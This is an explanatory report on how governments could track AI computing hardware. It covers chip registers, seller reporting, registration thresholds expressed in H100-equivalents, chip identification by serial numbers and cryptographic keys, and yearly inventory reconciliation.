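# Tracking AI computing power: chip registers, seller reports and access through data centres

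## Why computing hardware is tracked, and how it is measured

An AI chip is a processor specialised for performing, in parallel, the huge numbers of multiplications and additions that artificial intelligence requires. The best-known examples are Nvidia's H100 and its newer Blackwell line; others include Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) and Amazon's Trainium. People in the industry also call these chips accelerators or, because Nvidia's descend from graphics processors, data-centre GPUs. Developers connect thousands of them in data centres, first to train a model and then to run it for customers. Compute is the usual word for the resulting computing power and for the hardware that supplies it.

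The United States has restricted the export of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and has tightened and loosened the rules several times. A government that restricts who may have such chips, or that wants to know who is training the largest models, has to find out where the chips are and who is using them. Three measures could help. A register is an official record of which AI chips exist, who holds them and where. Seller reporting obliges chip makers, server makers, distributors and resellers to tell an authority what they sold, to whom and for what destination. The third measure is to sell customers access to chips over a network instead of the chips themselves, which stay in a data centre that somebody can monitor.

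### From design to data centre

Most companies that design AI chips, including Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, send their designs to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other firms. That foundry is nearly always TSMC in Taiwan. *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research organisation Epoch AI, describes how few firms are involved in each step. TSMC etches the finest circuits with machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, produces. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make most of the high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that is the most expensive part of the chip.

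The next step is packaging, which joins the pieces of silicon that do the calculating to the stacks of memory beside them. TSMC does this too for high-end chips, using a process called CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* tracks. Huawei is the main exception. Because US controls restricted its access to TSMC, it has built up a separate manufacturing chain for its Ascend chips, which made up roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025.

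After packaging, a server maker mounts the chips in machines with ordinary processors and networking equipment. A distributor or reseller may then sell those machines on. A data centre supplies the space, power and cooling, and a user runs software on the chips, often from far away. The chip designer's accounts may not show who that user is. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a public estimate of who holds the world's AI chips, notes that sellers such as Nvidia record revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, which can be a server assembler. Weeks or months can then pass before the chips are running.

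### The case for watching hardware, and its weak points

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, described a way for governments to check that nobody had trained a large model in breach of agreed rules. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model held in the chip's memory. The developer would keep a record of how it trained the model, and inspectors would examine a random sample of its chips to test whether the snapshots matched the record.

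All of this depends on a complete list of chips. If a developer declares 100,000 chips and hides another 20,000, inspectors can examine every declared chip and find nothing wrong. Shavit therefore wanted the countries that produce AI chips to monitor the supply chain and account for every chip, an early form of both the register and seller reporting.

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, gave the general argument. Anyone can copy data, algorithms and trained models, and the original owner still has them afterwards. Chips are objects. The paper names four properties that follow from this or come with it:

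- Large AI projects are detectable, because they take thousands of chips in a big building that draws a great deal of power.
- Chips are excludable: a seller can keep one from a buyer, which is much harder to do with a file.
- Computing power is quantifiable.
- A few firms dominate the key steps of production.

The paper discusses several policies, including an international chip registry and compulsory reports from cloud providers and developers on the compute they use for training. Of the ideas it lists, the cloud reports and the point about exclusion together come closest to the later idea of selling access to hardware instead of the hardware itself. Its 19 authors did not agree on which of the policies, if any, would be desirable.

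The argument for tracking hardware is strongest for the largest projects, which still need tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and weaker for smaller ones. A small model can be dangerous in a narrow field, and its developer may need only a few consumer graphics cards. Better algorithms let developers reach the same result with less hardware, so a rule based on the amount of hardware catches less over time. Shavit also concedes that once a large model exists, people can copy it undetectably and run it on consumer hardware.

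A second difficulty is that training a harmful model takes the same equipment as training a harmless one. A register can show that a company has the means to train a harmful model, but other evidence is needed to establish whether it has done so.

A register would also have to account for chips already sold. Shavit wrote in 2023 that there were hundreds of thousands of them, many without the security features his scheme needed, and that governments might be unable to find some of them. The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million by late 2025, by Epoch AI's count, so a register opened now would start with a much longer backlog. The concentration of chip manufacturing does not help much in tracing these chips, because TSMC sells to the designers, who are several sales away from the final user. Chips are also smuggled, and Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million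 H100s' worth of computing power had reached China this way by the end of 2025.

### Three purposes with different needs

Governments have three reasons to track chips, and a system that serves one of them well may be nearly useless for another.

Enforcing export controls means keeping particular chips away from particular places and buyers. The authority needs to know where each shipment went and whether it is still there a year later. It cares more about individual chips, resale and false addresses than about what an approved customer computes, and it has to expect that some buyers are lying.

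To oversee large AI developers at home, a regulator needs to know which companies command enough compute to train the most capable models, and whether they are doing so. This requires tracking each developer's total compute, including what it rents, but the regulator has little use for the serial numbers of chips in known data centres. Tracking is also easiest at home because, as Shavit points out, a government can require companies within its borders to keep records and can punish those that break the rules.

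An international agreement is the most demanding case. If two countries agree to limit the training of certain models, each must verify that the other is complying without trusting the other's officials or seeing its companies' secrets. Shavit models the inspected party as a "covert adversary", one that would break the rule only if it could still appear compliant. An incomplete list of chips is of little use against such a party, which would use the unlisted ones. He draws his precedents from arms control. Under the START treaties, Russia let American inspectors examine its missiles at random because it gained the same assurance about American missiles.

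### Measuring a chip

The number of chips is a poor measure of computing power, because a new chip can be many times as powerful as an old one. Grunewald and Phenicie's *How AI Chips Are Made* cites an analysis that attributes about 40% of the growth in training compute to the use of more chips, about 27% to better chips and about 33% to longer training runs. A register that recorded only the number of chips would miss the improvement in chips, and no inventory of hardware captures the length of training runs.

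US export law measures a chip by its total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = peak operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the numbers

The bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses to store each number. Shorter numbers are less precise but quicker to process. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. On 8-bit numbers it can perform about 1,979 trillion, and 1,979 × 8 also gives about 15,800. Because halving the bit length roughly doubles the speed, a rating that didn't multiply by bit length would depend on which speed the chip's maker chose to quote.

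The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls, simplified its entry for AI chips with a rule in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Companies that apply for a licence to export AI chips must now also state the total TPP of each item, according to the copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile. For a thousand H100s, that would be about 15.8 million.

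Researchers usually prefer a more intuitive unit, the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of estimated shipments, converts chips to this unit by dividing their peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of the H100. Google's TPU v7 is worth about 2.3 H100-equivalents, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million. In most cases, TPP gives the same ratio between two chips.

Both units measure peak arithmetic speed, but real work also depends on memory and on how fast chips exchange data. Leaving these out has become a more serious problem. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that work through long tasks on their own) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold. A Russian trade-press report on the same data, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), gives an example: by Epoch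 AI's model, one Nvidia GB300 does eight times the agent work of an H200, an older Nvidia chip, though its lead in peak operations is far smaller. In a test on a real system, however, the GB300 reached only about half the throughput the model predicted. TPP has the advantage that anyone can calculate it from a specification sheet.

### Who owns, hosts and uses the stock

Designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by the end of 2025, and the chips' combined computing power also happened to be about 20 million H100-equivalents. Nvidia accounted for about half of the chips and over 66% of the computing power. Not all of it was in use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the amount in operation at about 16 million H100-equivalents if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six. These totals go out of date quickly because designers'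 quarterly sales of computing power have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

Ownership of AI compute is increasingly concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had around 5 million H100-equivalents, about a quarter of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). A register of the chips owned by these five American companies could cover most of the world's AI compute, but it would miss smuggled chips, which are held by others.

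A chip's owner, host and user can be three different companies in three different countries. For example, a Dutch investment company might buy 8,000 H100s and put them in a Norwegian data centre under a colocation contract, in which the data centre's operator supplies space, power and cooling but owns none of the servers. A software developer in Brazil might then rent the whole cluster over the internet. Customs papers would show Norway, the purchase contract would show the Netherlands, and only the rental agreement would show Brazil. Because the Brazilian company never takes delivery of the chips, a control on shipments would not by itself restrict it.

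Real arrangements are often as tangled. In 2026 xAI, which is now part of SpaceX and goes by the name SpaceXAI, agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to its competitor Anthropic. Microsoft rents chips from neoclouds, newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, and then rents them to its own customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers were using in December 2025, whoever owned it:

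| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% range | Whose chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Rented, chiefly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Presumably mostly its parent company's |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Rented, chiefly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Presumably mostly its parent company's, some rented |
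| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Mostly its own |

A list of owners would leave out OpenAI and Anthropic almost entirely, which is a serious gap for a domestic regulator that wants to know about the largest developers.

Chip companies do not consistently publish what they sell, so Epoch AI estimates sales from earnings reports, analysts' estimates and press coverage. Most of its sales ranges, like those above, span a factor of about two. It is most confident about Nvidia and least confident about Amazon.

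Estimates of China's computing power depend on what is counted. Epoch AI calculates from customs and production data that, by location, about 10% of the world's AI compute has ended up in China since 2022, against 72% in the United States. Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and anything they rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tried to count everything China can use, including chips it reaches remotely, and arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. A separate estimate, based on what China's AI models would need, gave nearly the same number. Even so, ChinaTalk trusts the result only to within an order of magnitude, mainly because so little is known about smuggling and about how much computing power China rents abroad.

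## Deciding which chips and sites must be registered

Estimates of who holds how much AI computing power vary widely, partly because few owners have to declare their chips. Whoever sets up a register must first decide whether the law will require people to declare every chip above a certain performance, every site above a certain size, or some combination of the two.

With a chip line, the owner of any sufficiently powerful chip must register it and its location, whether it is one of 50,000 in a data centre or the only one in a university basement. This suits export control, where the authority has to follow individual chips from sale to sale. A chip line misses slower chips, no matter how many someone connects, and it costs the most to maintain, because the register would list millions of chips and need correcting after every resale.

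Under a site threshold, operators must register any building above a certain size. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) discusses a version that would include data centres without AI chips if they could later be converted to AI use. There are far fewer buildings than chips, and the paper cites an estimate of about 500 data centres worldwide with more than 10 megawatts of capacity. But over 80% of the electricity that data centres use goes to work other than AI, so many entries would be irrelevant. Some of the buildings run classified government networks, and their owners would resist inspection. A site threshold also misses small sites, and it becomes less effective if developers spread training over many sites.

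Scher and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would track chips first, because an inspector who enters a data centre ends up looking for AI chips anyway and a government could hide a site of moderate size. By their estimate, 5,000 H100s draw about 6 megawatts, as much as some 5,500 American homes, and many ordinary data centres have enough capacity for that. Their argument assumes a state trying to cheat on a treaty. For domestic regulation, they accept that watching data centres may be enough.

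A government can also require only owners with holdings above a set size to register, and have them list every chip. Owners of single chips then don't have to register, and inspectors get a list that they can check against the machines. For most purposes this looks like the best of the three designs, although an export-control authority would also want to know about small holdings. Malaysia may be moving towards a combination. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres would have to disclose both their GPU imports and their power use (The Vanguard USA, 2026).

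### Six thresholds in H100s

Governments and researchers have stated their thresholds in operations per second, watts and TPP (the export-control measure, which multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of its numbers). These thresholds are easier to compare when converted to H100s. One H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second and has a TPP of 15,824.

| Threshold | What it measures | Working | H100s |
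|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | One networked cluster | 10^20 ÷ (989 × 10^12) | About 101,000 |
| AI Diffusion Rule (2025), country allocation | Chips going to one country | 790,000,000 ÷ 15,824 | About 50,000 |
| AI Diffusion Rule (2025), small orders | Chips going to one recipient in a year | 26,900,000 ÷ 15,824 | About 1,700 |
| 1 megawatt, discussed by Scher and Thiergart | Power use of one data centre | 1,000,000 watts ÷ 1,000 watts per chip | About 1,000 |
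| BIS rule of November 2026 | Computing power offered to certain foreign companies | 12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 | About 760 |
| MIRI treaty draft (2025) | One cluster | 253,184 ÷ 15,824 | 16 |

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the highest threshold. Companies had to report any cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second if its machines were in a single data centre and exchanged data at over 100 gigabits a second. Data Center Dynamics' *Biden AI executive order says companies will have to report large compute* notes that the report had to include each cluster's total computing power, but that the order did not specify which number precision counted. The threshold equals about 101,000 H100s at 16-bit precision but about 50,500 at 8-bit, where the chip runs twice as fast. A company with 70,000 H100s could not have worked out from the 10^20 figure alone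 whether it had to report. A threshold in TPP avoids this problem because TPP multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the operation.

This threshold could have applied to only a handful of owners. The roughly 20 million H100-equivalents shipped by the end of 2025 could make up at most about 200 clusters of that size. Smaller clusters could still train very large models. The order also required developers to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A cluster exactly at the threshold, running at half its theoretical speed, could do that much training in about 23 days. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would take less than eight months, and its owner would have had to report only the model, not the cluster.

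*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), a proposed rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), would have made the reports a regular duty. BIS kept the figure of 10^20 but raised the networking threshold to 300 gigabits a second. Companies would have reported every quarter and included their plans for the next six months, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*. Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* explains that the duty would have applied to those acquiring a large cluster as well as those who already had one. BIS expected the rule to affect only a small number of "well-resourced technology companies", as quoted in Hinckley Allen's *Executive Branch Continues to Take Steps to Regulate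 AI*. In January 2025, four months after the proposal, President Trump revoked the order that was its main basis.

The two figures from the AI Diffusion Rule were export limits, but they show what BIS regarded as a small or a large quantity a few months after its reporting proposal. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes an exemption for up to 26.9 million TPP a year to any one recipient, which the government did not consider a significant risk to national security. Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) gives the default allocation for most countries as 790 million TPP. BIS never enforced the rule.

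A one-megawatt threshold is the least exact of these measures. Scher and Thiergart equate a megawatt with about 1,000 H100s, or 1,000 watts each, but their own figure of 6 megawatts for 5,000 H100s implies 1,200 watts each, or about 830 per megawatt. They think up to tens of thousands of data centres would exceed the threshold, most of them without AI chips. The advantage of a power threshold is that an authority can check it against electricity records without entering the building.

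The BIS rule of November 2026 restricts access to computing power for companies based in China and certain other countries, with a threshold of 12 million TPP. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the threshold applies to the computing power offered to such a company, at one data centre or across linked ones. A data centre with 50,000 H100s would therefore fall below the threshold if it offered a Chinese customer only 700 of them. An authority could not apply this threshold using only a list of data centres and their sizes, because it would also need to know their customers.

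The lowest threshold by far is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI that would ban large AI training runs. It would require countries to register any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, so two standard eight-chip H100 servers would be exactly at the threshold and a third would exceed it. Countries would also have to register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the total for 16 H100s. Nine chips with twice the H100's memory would exceed that limit.

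The threshold of 16 H100s follows from the draft's limits on training. The draft requires approval for training runs above 10^22 operations and bans those above 10^24. With 8-bit numbers and at half their peak speed, 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach the first limit and two years to reach the second. Someone with an unregistered cluster could therefore break the lower limit quite easily but would need a long time to break the higher one. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in mid-2025, so the threshold would affect very few private individuals. Scher and colleagues say that their numbers are guesses and that the threshold might have to come down to eight.

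The highest threshold is more than 6,000 times the lowest, mostly because they serve different purposes. A regulator who wants to know which companies can train the largest models doesn't need a list of 17-chip clusters, but a treaty inspector looking for a secret project might.

### Gaming cards, older chips and foreign designs

Gaming and workstation cards can do AI work too. Scher and Thiergart define an AI chip using the criteria in US export controls, which include total performance and whether the maker markets the chip for data centres. The marketing criterion helps exclude gaming cards. Owners could still pool these cards, as cryptocurrency miners have done, but registering ordinary people's computers would be a serious intrusion on privacy. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblowers or intelligence agencies to notice any very large collection.

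The MIRI draft counts the combined capacity of any hardware that could run AI, without separating AI chips from other chips. If a gaming card has a third of an H100's computing power, one card is far below the registration threshold, but 49 in one building would exceed it. Since the definition includes chips that are merely in the same place, a design studio with 50 good workstations might have to register. A register using this approach would probably need an exemption for cards without fast connections between them, similar to the networking condition in Executive Order 14110.

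Chips sold before the register opens are a larger problem. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart knew of no central record of the millions of AI chips already in existence. A government could register only new sales and wait for the older chips to become a small share of total computing power. If the total grew 2.5-fold a year, in line with recent sales, that share would fall to 40% after one year and 16% after two. This approach might satisfy a regulator who watches the largest developers, because those developers keep buying new hardware. It would do little for a treaty, because the 16% would still amount to some 20 million H100-equivalents if the register had opened at the end of 2025.

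The alternative is to make current holders declare their chips. How low the threshold can be then depends on whether the authority could find holders who didn't declare. Scher and colleagues think that sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find and that those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect detection to become quite difficult below 100. They suggest that a treaty could require declarations in stages, with sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents declared in the first ten days and those above 10,000 in the next 30. However, this would give a government that meant to cheat more time to hide its smaller sites.

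Single chips could remain unregistered even then. The draft asks governments only to make reasonable efforts to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent, so that they notice when somebody assembles a new cluster. Scher and colleagues doubt that many unregistered chips would remain once every cluster was registered, but nobody has tested this.

The definitions easily cover chips designed outside US control. A threshold set in TPP applies to any chip, and the MIRI draft gives CloudMatrix 384, a Huawei system built from 384 Ascend chips, as an example of a cluster above its threshold. Getting information about these chips is harder, because an American authority can oblige Nvidia to report its sales but has much less power over Huawei. The authority would have to rely on whoever imported or installed the chips.

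Those people may have reasons to keep quiet. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips "risks violating" US export rules and advised users to check first that their supplier has the necessary authorisations, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. An owner who registered Ascend chips with an American authority could be admitting an offence. A government that wants complete entries may have to promise not to use them as evidence.

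### How designers respond, and how thresholds age

Designers have repeatedly built chips to fit just under export thresholds. The US rules of October 2022 covered chips that were both powerful and quick at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 for the Chinese market with slower connections but the same speed at AI arithmetic. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) reports that in October 2023 BIS replaced the test of connection speed with one of performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by the area of its silicon. The new test covers small, efficient chips that a buyer could use in large numbers instead of larger ones. Nvidia then made the H20, which has about 15% of the H100's TPP but more and faster memory, which is valuable for running a finished model.

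A register gives designers less reason to do this, because registering a chip is much less of a burden than losing the right to sell it. A register could still sensibly copy another part of the 2023 rules, in which BIS created a "gray zone" of chips below the main threshold whose sellers had to notify it in advance. The register could have a lower band in which owners gave only their name and the number of chips.

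Thresholds also go out of date, and improvements in hardware and algorithms require opposite corrections. Scher and Thiergart cite estimates that the computing power a dollar buys grows about 1.3-fold a year. At that rate, the 16 H100-equivalents that cost $500,000 in 2025 would cost about $135,000 in 2030, and many more small firms and laboratories would cross the MIRI threshold, which is a reason to raise it. But better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of about three every year. By the paper's arithmetic, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would take only about 1,000 in 2024, so a regulator would have to lower the threshold to keep covering models of that ability.

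Whether to raise or lower the threshold depends on the regulator's purpose. Owners of the most hardware also benefit from better algorithms, so they still tend to have the most capable models. A regulator who cares only about the leading developers can therefore raise the threshold as those developers grow. A regulator who wants to stop anyone from reaching a fixed level of capability has to lower it as algorithms improve, and will end up with more entries in the register every year.

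A threshold based on power also allows more computing power below it as chips become more efficient. The work chips do per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year, so after two years at that rate, a building just under 1 megawatt could hold around two and a half times as much computing power. A fixed TPP threshold doesn't have this problem.

In all these cases, someone must have the authority to change the number. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, criticises the Act for allowing changes to this threshold without providing a formula for them, while the computing power used to train leading models has doubled about every six months. Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) was more flexible in its section on foreign customers of American cloud companies, where the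 figures applied only until the Secretary of Commerce set others, which the Secretary could revise as necessary.

### Signs of a badly set threshold

If the registration threshold is too low, the register fills with trivial entries. An authority can measure this by ranking the entries by size and adding up their TPP. If the largest 200 of 10,000 entries hold 97% of the computing power, a regulator interested in leading developers is spending most of its effort on entries that hold the other 3%. An authority looking for smuggled chips might still find those smaller entries useful.

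Large holdings just below the line are harder to see because they are not in the register. Ansari notes that the compute rules in the European Union, the United States and Britain all relied on figures that companies reported about themselves. To learn about holdings below the line, the authority needs another source, such as sellers' records or a survey of a random sample of smaller holders. Under the MIRI line, it would be suspicious if an unusual number of buyers each had exactly two eight-chip servers, especially if the buyers shared an owner or an address. The authority can also compare the total registered computing power with an independent estimate for the country. A large difference means that the line is too high, that people are hiding chips, or that the estimate is wrong. Surveying a sample of holders just below the line is a cheap way to start finding out which.

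## Setting up and keeping the register

Once lawmakers have decided which chips belong in the register, the registrar has to open a record for each one and keep it correct for the rest of the chip's life. The registrar has to be able to tell chips of the same model apart. If the register shows only that a Norwegian data centre holds 8,000 H100s, the owner could sell 500 of them, replace them with broken ones and still pass a count.

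### Telling one chip from another

Chip makers already give their products serial numbers. A printed number costs almost nothing, and an inspector can read it even if the chip is broken or still in its box. But anyone can scratch it off or print it on something else. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*, a briefing from a British think tank, describes how smugglers can pass an audit by showing replica servers that don't work while the real chips are elsewhere. If the replicas carried the real chips' serial numbers, they would match a register of printed numbers.

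A cryptographic key is much harder to copy. The maker builds a secret number, the private key, into the silicon and gives the registrar a matching public key. To check a chip, the registrar sends it a random number over the network. The chip combines this number with its private key to produce a signature, and the registrar uses the public key to confirm that the signature came from that private key. The registrar sends a new number each time, so a forger can't reuse an earlier signature.

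Nvidia already fuses keys into the H100 during manufacture, and the chip uses them to sign reports about its own software, as Ansari describes. Google uses a related method to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024), a Washington think tank.

A valid signature proves that a particular chip is switched on somewhere, but not who owns it, and locating it takes further measurements. A broken or boxed chip can't sign anything, so the register needs printed numbers as well. The signing key has to be part of the processor itself, because somebody could unsolder a separate security component and attach it to another chip.

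It is less certain how well these keys would withstand a determined attacker. Ansari sees a substantial gap between the security companies sell today and the security needed against a state with physical access to the chip. The research group Convergence Analysis concluded in *Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy* (2024) that extra security features would be difficult to build and that attackers could probably bypass them. But most smugglers lack a state's resources, and extracting the keys from 500 chips is much more work than printing 500 labels.

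Sastry and colleagues mention another possibility, the physically unclonable function, which identifies a chip by tiny random differences that arise in manufacture and that even the maker can't reproduce. They call this idea preliminary. A register that opened now would have to use serial numbers for every chip, and keys for models that have them.

### Opening a record and keeping it current

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes registering every chip when it is manufactured, as part of a worldwide system for pausing AI development. Registration is probably most practical after packaging and final testing, because many pieces of silicon turn out to be faulty before then and some products combine several pieces. Nvidia's B200, for example, has two large ones in a single package.

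A chip that left the factory without a record would escape every later check. Firearms registers have this problem with "ghost guns", privately made guns with no serial number. Sastry and colleagues think "ghost chips" are unlikely, because hardly anyone can build a factory that could make them. An established factory could still leave some of its chips unregistered. To detect this, an authority could put instruments on the manufacturing equipment or look for undeclared purchases of materials.

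*Toward a Global Regime* proposes fields for the serial number, ownership history, transfers, location and declared purpose. A working register would need a few more. The table shows a possible record for one of the 8,000 chips in the earlier example, which a Dutch company owned and kept in Norway.

| Field | Example | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Serial number and public key | Never |
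| Model and TPP | H100, 15,824 | Never |
| Server | Serial number of an eight-chip server | Installation, repair |
| Owner | The Dutch company and the people who control it | Sale |
| Host and address | The Norwegian data centre, hall 2 | Installation, move |
| Declared purpose | Rental to outside customers | When the owner changes it |
| Status | In use, in transit, in storage, under repair, lost or destroyed | Every event |
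| Evidence | Seller's report, owner's declaration or inspection, with the date | Every event |

The registrar should keep the old values whenever a field changes, since an investigator may need to know who held the chip two years ago.

When chips are sold, both the seller and the buyer should have to confirm the transfer. Otherwise a seller could claim to have passed its chips to a buyer who never received them. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a chain of custody in which the latest recorded holder is responsible if a chip disappears. This rule gives sellers a strong reason to get the buyer's confirmation promptly. The rule works badly if the latest holder is a shell company that has since closed, so the registrar should find out who controls a buyer before accepting its confirmation.

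When the chips arrive, the owner reports the address and the servers they are in, and the registrar can request the first signatures from the chips. If the chips later move, the old site should report their departure and the new site their arrival. In between, their status is "in transit", and the registrar can ask about any chip that stays in transit for more than a few weeks. A resale follows the same steps as the original sale.

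Chip failures require many updates to the register. Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald, in CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), estimate that about 5% of AI chips in heavy use fail each year. They multiplied the annual rate of about 0.9% implied by Nvidia's A100 specification by roughly five, because Nvidia chips in an older supercomputer, Titan, had failed about five times as often as specified. The estimate is rough, but at that rate a register of a million chips would have to record 50,000 failures a year. The owner often receives a replacement with a different identifier. If nobody reports the exchange, the register lists the old chip instead of the new one, though the total is still correct.

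Destruction is the easiest event to fake, because there is nothing left to inspect. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would forbid countries to destroy AI chips without oversight. A domestic register could accept a recycler's certificate that lists every identifier, and require an official to be present when an owner scraps a large batch. It should also keep the records of destroyed chips, in case a chip reported as destroyed later signs a message.

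### Who keeps the register and who reports to it

Proposals for a chip register agree on most of this procedure but differ over who would keep the register, who would have to report and who could read the entries.

| Design | Keeper | Who reports | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fist and Grunewald | BIS | Exporters, then owners | BIS |
| Convergence Analysis | BIS | Makers, then anyone who transfers a chip | US government |
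| Sastry and colleagues | An international body, not specified | Makers, sellers and resellers | Left open |
| Belfield | The United States and its allies | At least six large companies | Participating governments |
| Non-profit registrar | An international non-profit organisation | Makers, then buyers and sellers | Everyone, by default |

Fist and Grunewald would have BIS register exported chips. Exporters would need a licence, which BIS would normally grant, with reporting as one of its conditions. Owners would then report if they resold, destroyed or lost a chip. BIS already has the powers to do this, and they point to a similar reporting duty for certain exported high-performance computers. But the register would leave out chips that never leave the United States, where most of the world's AI compute is, so it would be of little use to a regulator overseeing American developers.

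In the design by Convergence Analysis, chipmakers would register their chips regardless of destination. Nvidia and AMD had over 95% of the market for high-end AI chips in 2024, so the government would need to deal with only two or three companies. Tracking the chips after a sale abroad would be much harder. American companies already have to report transfers of certain military goods, but Convergence Analysis found no precedent for making two foreign companies report a transfer between themselves. BIS could try to impose such a requirement by expanding the foreign direct product rule, which applies US export law to some goods made abroad with American technology, and by threatening to cut off companies that refused. Convergence Analysis expects America's allies to object.

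Belfield thinks a minimal register could begin with reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, all of which are well able to track their chips. It could start quickly and would cover a large share of the world's computing power. However, it would leave out AMD, Oracle, the server makers and the neoclouds, and a smuggler is more likely to buy from a small reseller than from Microsoft.

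Countries that would never report to BIS might accept a non-profit organisation as registrar. It couldn't fine anyone or search a building, so it would depend on national laws or financial incentives. One idea is for the maker to pay a deposit of, say, 5% of a chip's price. Whoever held the chip would get the money back in five yearly instalments if the record was correct. For a $30,000 chip, each instalment would be $300, which might persuade a careless owner to keep the record up to date but would do little to deter a smuggler.

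The registrar needs reports from sellers as well as from the owners and data-centre operators whom Scher and Thiergart would require to register their chips. Owners and operators know best where the chips are, but they also have the most reason to lie about them. Sellers have less reason to lie about a chip they no longer own, but they don't know what happened to it after the sale. The registrar can use sellers' monthly reports to check what owners declare.

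### The yearly count

At least once a year, each holder should count its chips and compare the result with the register. Suppose a company begins the year with 10,000 chips, receives 4,000, sells 1,500 and scraps 100. It should then have

10,000 + 4,000 − 1,500 − 100 = 12,400 chips

but its staff find only 12,350. The missing 50 would be worth about $1.5 million at mid-2025 prices for H100s.

Before asking for an explanation, the registrar should ask for the identifiers of all the chips the staff found. Comparing them with the register might show that 130 registered chips are missing and 80 unregistered ones are present. The count is still 50 short, but the register is wrong about 210 chips, probably in many cases because replacements weren't reported. If 50 chips are missing and there are no extra ones, the histories of the missing chips are the best clue.

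| Possible explanation | What the missing chips have in common | Who can confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| They failed and are away for repair | Little: they come from many servers and deliveries | The maker or repairer |
| The delivery was 50 short | They belong to one delivery and were never installed | The seller and the carrier |
| The company sold 1,550, not 1,500 | They were stored or installed with the chips it sold | The buyer |
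| Staff overlooked a storeroom | Their last recorded location is the same | Someone who counts again |
| Someone stole or diverted them | Possibly nothing | Customs, the police or a later sighting |

Repairs are the most innocent explanation, and the registrar can check whether they are plausible. The company held about 11,200 chips on average over the year. If 5% failed, there would be 560 failures, or about 47 a month, and repairs that took a month would explain almost the whole gap of 50 chips. But Nvidia's most favourable reliability figure for the A100 implies that only 0.67% fail each year. At that rate, about 75 chips would have failed over the year, and the gap would equal eight months of failures. The company's maintenance log should show which rate is closer to its own.

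The registrar should also check whether whole servers are missing. H100 servers usually hold eight chips, so missing servers could account for at most 48 of the 50 chips.

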